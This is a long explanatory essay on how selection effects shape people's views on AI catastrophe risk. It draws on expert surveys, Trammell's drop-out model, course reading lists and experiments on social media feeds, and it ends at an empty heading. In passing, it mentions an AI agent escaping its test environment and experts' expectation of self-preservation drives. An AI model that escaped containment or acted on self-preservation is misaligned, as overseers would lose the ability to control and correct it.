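# Correcting for one's own information diet on AI risk

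## What does it mean to have a selected information diet on AI risk?

A person's information diet on a subject is everything they have read, heard or watched about it. AI risk here means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. People have written far more about this than anyone can read, so every reader's view rests on a small part of the existing arguments. Courses, colleagues, reading lists, feeds and friends select that part. The selection varies between readers and can leave someone with a one-sided diet that they did not choose and may not notice.

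Judith and Owen are two invented readers. Judith studied philosophy and then took an eight-week course on AI safety. Owen has worked for six years as a machine-learning engineer, and he formed his views from technical papers, colleagues and the systems he has had to repair. Both read carefully, and everything they read was honest and competent. Judith thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is a little under 50%, while Owen puts it at about 1%.

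The September 2026 Scripps News article *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* gives an idea of what Judith and Owen might have read. In it, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, points out that people already ask AI models which laboratory experiments to run. He finds it easy to imagine a much more capable model tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, compares such a project to building with Lego without instructions. Sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Larsen is talking about whether a model could find a human helper and Xing about whether the work would succeed, so they could both be correct. Judith's course assigned several pieces with arguments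 like Larsen's, while Owen's colleagues share pieces with arguments like Xing's.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered into two outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. When asked to rate their agreement on a five-point scale that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, engineers and researchers in industry averaged 3.57 and safety researchers averaged 1.57. However, safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship. The survey was also taken at one moment, so it can't show whether people's reading shaped their outlook or they chose reading that fit the outlook they already had.

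Judith and Owen disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good. People's estimates of this probability, often called their p(doom), cover almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with the warning that definitions of "doom" differ. The research group AI Impacts collected answers from 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, and about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. Only one in ten of the researchers invited replied. Below, "concerned" refers to people with high estimates and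 "sceptical" to people with low ones.

### The requirement of total evidence

Philosophers' requirement of total evidence bears directly on the two readers. It holds that a person should base a belief on everything relevant they know, not just part of it. Barrett and Sober (2020), in *The Requirement of Total Evidence*, call it a mainstay of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats beliefs as probabilities and describes how to revise them in light of evidence. They were defending it against Peter Fisher Epstein, who had devised cases where he argued it leads to mistaken conclusions. The rule has critics, but it remains the standard view.

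The rule exists because new information can cancel the support that older information gave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) uses the example of a man who says that his name is Fritz. Normally, his saying so is enough reason to believe it. If a credible witness then says that the man's name is Leopold, the listener has evidence against his claim, which philosophers call a rebutting defeater. If the listener learns instead that the man is a pathological liar, that is an undercutting defeater, which removes the reason to believe his claim without suggesting another name.

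A person's total evidence includes how a text reached them as well as the text itself. If Judith comes across Xing's argument, she has a rebutting consideration to weigh against Larsen's (a consideration is any single argument or piece of evidence on the question). Suppose she learns instead that the organisers of her course picked the readings in order to explain why the risk is serious. This doesn't make any of the readings worse, but it weakens her inference from "nearly everything I have read points towards danger" to "nearly everything there is to read points towards danger". How far her estimate should then move depends on what she can infer about the texts she hasn't seen.

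Some arithmetic shows how far a lopsided sample can mislead a reader even when every item in it is true. An observation's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A reader updates by multiplying their starting odds by the ratio for each new item. Suppose exactly twenty independent considerations bear on the catastrophe hypothesis, ten with a ratio of 2 and ten with a ratio of ½. Judith and Owen both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each reads seven items.

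| Reader | Items with ratio 2 | Items with ratio ½ | Combined ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judith | 5 | 2 | 8 | 47% |
| Owen | 2 | 5 | 1/8 | 1.4% |
| Someone who has read everything | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Both readers judged every item correctly and multiplied correctly, and no author exaggerated. The whole gap between 47% and 1.4% arises because the readers received different sets of seven items, and each treated their set as if it had been selected without favoring either kind. Real arguments overlap, and people dispute their strength as well as their number, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

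A text that a reader has missed can also matter even if it contains no new facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Darwin's theory weakened the case for a divine designer. The theory gave a second explanation for the features of living things that had seemed to require a designer, and arguably that alone reduced the support those features gave to the case for one. Similarly, a report that an AI agent broke out of its test environment is alarming to a reader who knows only one explanation, that the agent was seeking power. If an engineer points out that a badly built test could have rewarded the same behaviour, the reader has to divide the report's support between two explanations, and may still find the alarming one more plausible.

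### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Information diets become lopsided in different ways. Researchers call some of these "bubbles" and "chambers", but according to *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025), they define the terms so differently that their findings sometimes can't be compared. The most influential attempt to separate the two is the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles* (2020). Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a social setting where relevant voices have been left out, perhaps by accident, and an echo chamber as one whose members have learned to distrust opposing voices in advance.

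Owen's workplace is an epistemic bubble. Nobody there sneers at the literature on AI catastrophe; it simply never comes up, because the team talks about whatever is breaking that week. His colleagues are reliable people, which does not help. Nguyen imagines someone whose whole network consists of intelligent, trustworthy professors of aesthetics. That person would hear all about new developments in opera and ballet and could miss the country's slide into fascism. The reliability of each member guarantees nothing about the coverage of the group. (A filter bubble, the writer Eli Pariser's term, is the special case in which personalised technology such as a search engine or a feed does the leaving out.)

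An example of an echo chamber would be an online forum of concerned readers who believe that anyone in the industry who plays down the risk is protecting their shares. Owen posts a careful technical objection. The members have been told to expect such objections from engineers, so his post confirms the prediction, and they trust whoever made it a little more. Nguyen calls this manoeuvre "evidential pre-emption", a term from the philosopher Endre Begby. A sceptical forum can work in the same way if its members believe that every warning about AI is either marketing by AI companies or a bid for grants. Field observes that online debate about AI risk has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Such labels let listeners dismiss a speaker before hearing the argument.

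This is why more exposure to opposing arguments should correct a bubble but may not correct an echo chamber. If someone hands Owen a good paper on AI catastrophe, he has no prior reason to distrust it and will probably read it as he reads other papers. The forum's members already see opposing arguments but are unwilling to give them weight, and seeing more may harden their views. Nguyen relies on research by Jamieson and Cappella, which found that listeners of the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh kept their beliefs despite frequent contact with contrary views. That research is about partisan politics and applies to AI forums only by analogy.

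Distrust is sometimes reasonable. Nobody can check everything personally, and a financial interest is a fair reason to look harder at what an engineer or a safety organisation claims. On Nguyen's account, the problem arises when a group discounts people solely because they are outsiders. Echo chambers also vary in degree, as *What’s so bad about echo chambers?* (2023) stresses. An isolated cult may cut off all dissent, while most online groups let some of it through, even if only to ridicule it.

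The same paper considers a more basic question, whether a one-sided diet does any harm when that side is right. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that it need not. In her view, someone who learns about climate change from a reputable scientist gains nothing by also consulting a denier, and risks picking up false beliefs. She locates the problem with echo chambers in what circulates in them, not in their structure. The paper argues in response that even a truthful echo chamber harms its members, because they never develop reasons that could withstand a challenge. Lackey's argument is strong when a reader can tell independently which sources are reliable, but it is less helpful to Judith or Owen. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more and 49% put it lower, so neither reader can appeal to settled science to justify leaving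 out the other's texts.

In any such setting, agreement is easy to find and easy to overrate. Nguyen describes a man who believes in the Paleo diet and gathers advisers whom he trusts because they believe in it too. Their agreement should count for very little, even if each of them reached the belief independently, because he chose them in a way that guaranteed it. Audiences can mislead in a similar way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event on AI risk at Harvard, using a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60% band, while the researchers' median had been 5%. The paper suggests that self-selection probably explains part of the difference, along with a slight change of wording, a different answer format and more than two years of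 AI progress between the surveys. Still, a newcomer who assumed that the audience was representative of informed opinion would have concluded that even odds are a normal estimate.

Discussion may add to the effect through group polarization, the tendency of a like-minded group's average view to become more extreme after its members talk.

### People who have not met the argument

Judith and Owen each have an information diet on AI risk to correct, but much of the public may never have come across the case for AI catastrophe in any form. The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked public awareness of the subject for more than five years. Without mentioning AI, it asks Americans to list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It counts people as aware if they name AI, robots or computers, but not if they only say "technology", which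 is too vague. The share counted as aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

Each figure comes from about 300 English-speaking adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In samples of that size, chance alone can shift a percentage by four or five points either way, so the rise from 12 to 15% could be noise, but the rise from 24 to 34% probably is not. The surveys' author calls the method rough and reports that some participants contradict themselves or do not take the questions seriously. The author does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself and puts more trust in the upward trend.

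Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's previous survey also objected that a person may know the claim about AI and still rank three other dangers above it. The author accepted the point but doubted that it changes much, since few people have three other extinction risks seriously in mind. If the objection has any weight, the 66% who left AI out in 2026 include some who have heard the argument and rejected it. The coding can also overcount awareness, since someone who writes "robots" may be remembering a film.

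A closed question produced a very different result. In October 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Two months later, only 24% of the Observatory's respondents mentioned AI unprompted. The samples differ, and a respondent can call a danger likely without ranking it among the top three. But the YouGov question also supplies the idea that AI might destroy humanity, and a respondent can agree with it without having heard any argument for or against it.

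## How do communities and reading lists decide which arguments a person meets?

Whether someone hears more of the case for AI catastrophe depends largely on what they thought of the first part they heard. The economist Philip Trammell explained how this can mislead a whole community about the strength of its own case. Noosphere89 (2025) quoted his argument at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum that has long debated AI risk.

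### Trammell's drop-out model

The process starts when someone comes across an unusual claim and hears a first round of arguments for it. Trammell's examples are that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money and that Sikhism is true. How convincing the round seems depends on its real strength plus a random error, which is as likely to make the arguments seem stronger as weaker. If the round doesn't seem convincing enough, the person leaves. Otherwise, they say what still bothers them, and whoever is presenting the case answers with a second round, which they judge in the same way.

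Suppose 1,000 people begin a ten-step argument, and a random 80% of those who hear each step accept it.

| Step | People who hear it | People who leave | People who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 512 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 328 |
| 8 | 210 | 42 | 168 |
| 10 | 134 | 27 | 107 |

About 107 people accept the whole case. Only 134 heard the tenth step, so a believer can truthfully report that four out of five people who have heard all the arguments accept them. But if all 1,000 had been made to hear all ten steps, still only about 107, or 11%, would have accepted every one.

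The 893 people who left are a large majority, but they left for ten different reasons. Whichever sceptic a believer talks to, 80% of the people who judged the point that sceptic rejected think she is wrong about it, including all 107 believers. Trammell calls this an extremely secure-feeling position. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the conclusion is true, so the position would feel just as secure if the conclusion were false.

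The same numbers apply to a mistake that one person can make alone. If a conclusion needs all ten steps, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 11%. Someone who treats each step as settled once they find it likely will end up confident in something improbable. But some arguments for AI risk lead separately to the same conclusion, so rejecting one doesn't refute the others. For example, a reader who rejects the idea that AI systems will develop drives of their own can still worry that a person will use an AI system to make a virus. Multiplying the probabilities of such arguments together would understate the risk.

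Among real people, someone who accepts step three probably has an outlook that helps them accept step four. In that case, more than 107 people would reach the end, and most of those who left would leave early, so the later steps would have even fewer critics. Another LessWrong member, Charlie Steiner, suggested that people may sample all the arguments at different rates and then get fed up with the whole subject at once, but he doubted that this would change the result much.

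A sceptical case can lose people in the same way. Over several years, Owen's colleagues might argue that language models only predict text, that they have no aims, and that anyone could switch off a system that misbehaved. Engineers who doubt one of these claims may move to other teams or stop joining in. Those who remain in the discussion agree with each other, and each can remember a doubter whose objection nearly everyone else found weak.

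### When critics answer badly

Raemon, who also writes on LessWrong, objected that Trammell's model includes only who believes what and leaves out the quality of what critics write. He was at first reluctant to accept the case for AI risk because it was complicated, and he could imagine a clever speaker talking him into it whether or not it was true. He came to accept it over about four years, partly because he read critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and thought they had not understood or addressed the main points. He has since found critics who address most of those points. They haven't persuaded him that the risk is small, but he thinks some of them frame the problem in ways that could change what people should do about it.

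Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for the arguments they fail to answer, but held that the selection is so strong and so hard to remove that a reader can get only limited evidence from arguments at all. Trammell's model also partly predicts Raemon's experience. If a case has ten steps and a critic left at step three, a believer who knows all ten will find the critic's essay ignorant of most of the case, whether or not the case is right. Bad answers from critics who knew the later steps would be stronger evidence, but the person judging those answers would still be someone who found the steps convincing in the first place.

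In an exchange that Noosphere89 copied into the discussion, a writer called 1a3orn added that a weak step near the start of an argument can shield the later steps from criticism, because it drives away the people who would have objected to them. In the worked example, if only 20% accept step one and 80% accept each step after that, 200 people go on to step two and 27 reach the end. Steps two to ten then lose 173 people instead of 693, so there are a quarter as many informed objectors to those steps, even though the steps are no better than before.

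A leader's rudeness can make critics stop reading, and followers may then conclude that nobody can answer the leader's arguments. 1a3orn compared this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible opening story puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay. No one has to plan this, and 1a3orn argued that belief systems that happen to work this way will tend to survive.

None of this shows that a small group with a strange belief is wrong. Noosphere89 points out that in some fields a few people contribute far more than everyone else, so a handful of dissenters may have understood something first. An outsider can't easily tell whether the group's members did that or just happened to stay when others left.

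### A reader who kept coming back

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist in Finland, set aside the case for AI risk several times and kept returning to it. In 2018 she had just finished a master's degree in computer science and started work as an AI developer. Her professors had taught her that the real dangers of AI were biased data, military and surveillance uses, and lost jobs. That year she started going to a university club for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The first two people there who talked to her about catastrophic risk had studied philosophy.

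One of them recommended papers by the researcher Paul Christiano and *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines far cleverer than people. Hyvärinen found a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and took it for a list of good habits that industry would adopt anyway. She borrowed *Superintelligence* but soon gave up on it. In Trammell's model, she would count as someone who left at the first step.

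Hyvärinen's next response fits the model less well, because she neither rejected the case nor listened to more of it. She told people that she didn't know enough to have an opinion. Later she decided that she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem, which spared her from asking whether it was real. Meanwhile, a friend took AI risk less seriously because Hyvärinen, who knew about AI, seemed unworried, even though Hyvärinen was avoiding the question.

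In 2021 she read all of *Superintelligence*. Parts of it seemed so odd to her, including a passage about AIs built by aliens elsewhere in a multiverse, that she came away less worried than before. She found *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, far more credible. She also took an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) When she signed up, she asked for a discussion group that included someone with industry experience, but she did not get one. Few of the hundreds of participants seemed to have that background.

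Hyvärinen eventually asked her friends what they had read before they were convinced about AI risk. The most common answer was that they had always thought the subject important and had started reading for that reason. She also looked for people on the course who had known machine learning before they came to AI safety. Three replied, and all said that *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. The sample is very small, but it illustrates the random error in Trammell's model, since the book that put Hyvärinen off had drawn in three people with similar training.

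During the course she noticed that she was acting like a slightly different person, one who used the right slang, talked about what "we" should work on, and was relaxed about what future systems could do. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. She was afraid of both possible answers. If the risk was serious, almost everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong. If it wasn't, a movement she loved had made a huge mistake and she might have to leave it. By 2022 she had finished two books and a course and still had no settled view.

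If a member like this voices only her agreement, the group will overestimate how much its members agree and miss her objections. When Hyvärinen finally published her doubts, the course's designer accepted that its material had used "deception" ambiguously and rewrote the passage.

### Joining, hiring, deferring and voting

Hyvärinen's course already had few engineers from industry when the reading began. Courses attract some people and not others, partly because of how they describe themselves. BlueDot Impact, which has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, offers a free 25-hour course called *AGI Strategy*. The course's web page addresses people who have read some essays, watched some talks and concluded that the companies building AGI have no serious plan for making it go well. It promises them a start on a career in AI safety, a group of about eight peers and an AI safety expert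 to lead the discussions. BlueDot encourages anyone unsure whether they fit to apply, but someone who thinks the worry is misguided has little reason to take a 25-hour course on it.

Hiring and grants filter people further. BlueDot Impact lists employers of its former students, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, and directs applicants to grants. Someone who works full time on AI safety may have answered an advertisement, finished a course, won a grant and passed an interview. At each stage, people concerned about AI risk are more likely to apply and probably more likely to succeed, and some of them later write the material that new students read.

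Owen's part of the industry probably filters people in the opposite direction. An engineer who comes to believe the work could end in catastrophe has a reason to resign or move to a safety team. The people who stay interview and train the newcomers. But OpenAI is also on BlueDot's list of employers, so a student who arrived worried about AI companies can end up working for one.

Deference, or relying on other people's judgement, filters arguments less visibly. A concerned reader might listen only to people who have shown that they can think seriously about very strange futures. A clever person who considered such futures and judged them unlikely, or impossible to influence, would usually have moved on to other work without writing anything that would qualify them. The rule therefore excludes them for acting on their own conclusion. Sceptics have an equivalent rule of listening only to people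 who have built large AI models, which excludes anyone who refused to build them because they thought it too dangerous.

On forums, votes decide which comments people see first. The LessWrong discussion of Trammell's model put the highest-scoring comments at the top, an order that matters far more with four hundred comments than with four. Suppose seven in ten voters are concerned about AI risk, three in ten are sceptical, and people upvote only what they agree with. A concerned comment then gets seven upvotes for every three that an equally good sceptical comment gets. A reader who stops after the first few comments may see only concerned ones. If seven in ten voters were sceptical, the order would be reversed.

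At least one filter removes arguments from the concerned side. Some people may think dangerous AI is close because they can see how someone could build it, and they may keep quiet to avoid helping anyone do so. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks people are too quick to withhold ideas for this reason. Millidge would accept withholding an idea only under strict conditions, including strong evidence that it works on real systems at scale. Outsiders can't tell how many arguments go unpublished for this reason, or whether they are any good.

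### What the two sides know

If communities filter arguments in these ways, concerned and sceptical experts should be familiar with different concepts. Field tested this in the survey of 111 experts that found the two outlooks on AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Participants rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

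The safety concepts were these:

- The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want.
- Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.
- Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with almost any goal will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as their own survival.
- Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

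| Concept | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field reports the figures in the outer columns, and the middle column is the remainder. The survey's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the table, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The 63% includes people who had heard of it but knew nothing more, so at least 37% had heard of it, and the true figure is probably higher.

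Academics were somewhat less familiar with most of these ideas than the sample as a whole, and 70% of them were in the lowest familiarity category for instrumental convergence. Safety researchers knew the safety concepts better than the other respondents did but were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts, particularly harder ones such as Markov random fields, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another. But 44% of academics had also at most heard of those, so the harder concepts were specialist knowledge in both groups.

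Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool knew less of the safety literature than those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group also wanted AGI sooner, and tended to say that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The second group expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge. Field connects this to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's contrast between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which involves reasoning about very advanced systems and tolerating thought experiments that current technology makes implausible. A reader used to one approach may not recognise arguments from the other as evidence.

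The link is real but weaker than Field's conclusion suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which when squared means that it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some of the more striking contrasts rest on very few people. Among experts who knew scalable oversight fairly well or better, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, against 41% of the rest. But the first group can have had only about 25 people, so that 15% is about four people. The averages for safety researchers' beliefs are even less reliable. All nine match rounded multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7), which suggests that they come from only seven people.

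Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature. Trammell's model would produce the same correlation between familiarity and concern even if reading changed nobody's mind, because people who found the first argument plausible would read on and pick up terms like "instrumental convergence", while others would stop. Hyvärinen's friends, for example, began reading because they already thought the subject important. If the correlation did show that sceptics would worry more if they read more safety theory, the same logic would imply that safety researchers, who know less about machine learning, would worry less if they studied more of it. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, and their views barely changed, though one passage is a weak test of the effect of years of reading.

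People can also meet an argument without learning its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most respondents barely knew the term. An engineer may have thought the idea through without reading the people who named it, so the familiarity questions mostly measure whether someone has read a particular literature.

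### Counting two courses and a sceptic's list

Most of these filters are hard to observe, but anyone can inspect a reading list. BlueDot Impact publishes an outline of its course, and MIT AI Alignment publishes one for *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group. Gyges's essay is mainly a list of texts arguing against the view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and should therefore be banned.

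The count below covers course headings and the titled texts on Gyges's list. A course heading counts as "for" if it or the course's short description of it names a harm, danger or failure of AI, as "against" if it names objections or reasons for doubt, and as neutral otherwise. A text on Gyges's list counts as "for" if Gyges recommends it as a good argument for the danger, and as "against" if Gyges recommends it as a sound argument against near-certain doom or a ban.

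| List | Items | For | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, current outline | 25 headings | 5 | 1 | 19 |
| BlueDot Impact, earlier outline | 24 headings | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| MIT AI Alignment, spring 2026 | 9 headings | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gyges | 17 texts | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Headings are a crude measure, and counting the individual readings could change the totals for both courses. A session on what drives AI progress might include an article arguing that progress will stall, and a session on objections might include only weak ones. Most of the neutral headings are about technical methods, policy or careers. The MIT outline lists "debate" alongside monitoring, as a technique for supervising AI systems.

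The only heading for arguments against AI risk is "Examining the objections", which BlueDot has added since the earlier outline. It comes in the fourth of five units, after the sessions on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. By then, anyone those sessions failed to convince may have left, leaving mostly people who accepted the earlier material to hear the objections. If every heading got equal time, the objections would get one hour out of 25.

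This isn't dishonest. People who want to reduce a danger need to learn about it, and a first-aid course can reasonably take for granted that accidents happen. But Judith can't judge the balance of the wider debate from her syllabus.

Gyges's list is more one-sided than either course, and Gyges openly describes it as a review of writing that Gyges thinks is correct. It includes one passage from the other side, about an AI in a basement that improves itself so fast that it overtakes human society. Gyges quotes it to reply that modern AI needs far too much electricity for that.

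The list is also narrower than its seventeen titles suggest. Millidge wrote ten of them and Gyges wrote two. Gyges tried to choose texts that overlap little, but admits that these two partly repeat others. If Owen read the whole list, he would meet one researcher's outlook ten times, so he would be wrong to multiply the likelihood ratios as if he had seventeen independent considerations.

Gyges also gives readers a reason to distrust the other side. The essay argues that events have contradicted parts of the case for doom, that its supporters haven't changed their position, and that their position therefore doesn't rest on evidence. A reader who accepts this can dismiss the next concerned writer without reading them, which is the evidential pre-emption that Nguyen describes in echo chambers. To Gyges's credit, the essay says what would change its author's mind and names its argument about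 electricity as the weakest, since future systems might need much less of it.

Judith could add Gyges's list to her course and have texts from both sides, but they would not all be about the same question. Several of the seventeen criticize a proposed remedy without disputing the size of the danger. One argues that campaigning for a pause is a political mistake even if the campaigners are right about the risk. Gyges mainly disputes the claim that doom is nearly certain, but Judith puts the chance at a little under 50%, so she could accept every text on the list and still have to work out whether her own estimate was too high.

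## How much do feeds, search engines and chatbots narrow what people see?

Gyges and the organisers of Judith's course chose their texts by hand, but software selects much of what Judith and Owen read the rest of the time. A social media feed or video site also picks a few items out of an enormous number, but separately for each user. The selection can be one-sided even if nobody at the company has an opinion about AI.

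### How a ranked feed chooses

A ranked feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and, on many platforms, from strangers. For each post, a model estimates how likely the user is to click, like, comment or keep watching. The platform combines these estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Whatever the user does next becomes data for later estimates. Early social media feeds were chronological, showing posts from followed accounts with the newest first.

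A feed that responds to clicks can amplify small differences in taste. Suppose Judith clicks on 12% of the concerned posts about AI that she sees and 8% of the sceptical ones. Her feed starts with equal numbers of each. Every week after that, each kind's share of the feed equals its share of her clicks the week before.

| Week | Concerned posts | Sceptical posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
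| 3 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 6 | 88% | 12% |

Judith's taste never changes, and she keeps clicking on sceptical posts, but by week six she sees more than seven concerned posts for every sceptical one. If Owen had the opposite percentages, his feed would drift just as far the other way. Real platforms use more complicated formulas and may deliberately mix in some variety, so the table shows only what a loop of this kind could do. Researchers have to measure real users to find out what feeds actually do, and the large experiments have done that with American politics.

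### What Google shows and what people click

A person's information diet can be one-sided because of what a system shows them or because of what they choose from it. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, measured both for Google Search, using a browser extension that volunteers installed. They call the links a platform shows a person "exposure" and the links the person selects "engagement". According to Northeastern University, the analysis covered 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 results for 418 people in 2020.

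Participants' politics were only weakly and inconsistently related to how much partisan or unreliable news Google showed them. Nature Asia reports that in both years, people engaged with more partisan content overall than their search results contained. Unreliable news was also less common in the results than among the pages people went on to visit, and the gap was widest for strongly right-wing users. On this evidence, users narrowed what they saw more than Google did.

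However, a search engine can treat everyone alike and still give them a poor sample. If Judith and Owen both searched for "AI extinction" and got the same ten news reports about the same open letter, they wouldn't be in a filter bubble, but they wouldn't learn much about the arguments either. Also, the study covers news, whereas much of the writing about AI risk is in papers, forum posts and long interviews.

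### Rearranging Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change what consenting users saw for three months. Meta paid for the research but could not block the results.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured how one-sided ordinary feeds were. A Facebook model estimated whether each American user leaned liberal or conservative, and the team counted a friend, group or page as like-minded if it leaned the same way. The median user got 50.4% of their posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

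The experiment had 23,377 participants. For a random half of them, the researchers pushed posts from like-minded sources down the feed.

| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

More of the freed space went to neutral sources than to opposing ones. The participants' behavior also counteracted the change, because they were more likely than people with ordinary feeds to click on or respond to any given like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with an opposing one.

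The researchers found no measurable effect on any of the eight measures of people's attitudes they had chosen in advance, which included hostility towards the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. They also looked for effects in 272 subgroup comparisons and found none that held up.

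The treatment was mild. It cut like-minded posts from 143 a day to 92, but posts were classified by the politics of whoever shared them, so a conservative's fishing photographs counted as conservative. For the median Facebook user, only 6.9% of posts were about politics. At that rate, participants lost three or four like-minded political posts a day, while their friends, television and other websites did not change.

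In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) made a more drastic change by replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones on Facebook and Instagram. People found the new feeds duller. The group with ranked feeds spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, compared with 37% more for the chronological group, according to Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content. Again, neither polarization nor political knowledge changed significantly.

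People worried about filter bubbles often suggest switching to a chronological feed. In this experiment, the switch showed Facebook users more content from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. It also showed them more political posts from like-minded sources, as solomonmg points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, citing the study's supplement. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps the user's own choice of friends, which may be more one-sided than the ranking.

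Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the ranked one. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes. In separate data from Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

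Guess and colleagues' figures imply that the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and had applied from the first day, ordinary ranking would have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22%. But the fall began almost six weeks into the experiment, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, so nobody outside Meta can say how large the correction should be. The objection weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from bad sources more than it weakens the finding about opinions, because people who spent three months with quite different feeds still ended up with similar opinions.

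Scimex also describes a third experiment, which is a reason to consider what people know as well as their opinions. When the researchers removed reshared posts, political news in the feed fell by more than half. Polarization did not change, but the participants knew less about the news. Similarly, Judith's feed could omit an important argument for a year without changing her estimate, but she would know less about the debate than she thinks.

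The same project found that many links to political news reached mostly conservatives or mostly liberals. According to solomonmg, ranking did not make this division worse when each link was counted separately. Counting whole websites can be misleading, because a site such as YouTube looks balanced if both sides use it, even when they watch different videos. A podcast that interviews both Yampolskiy and LeCun would raise the same problem when measuring diets on AI risk.

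### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

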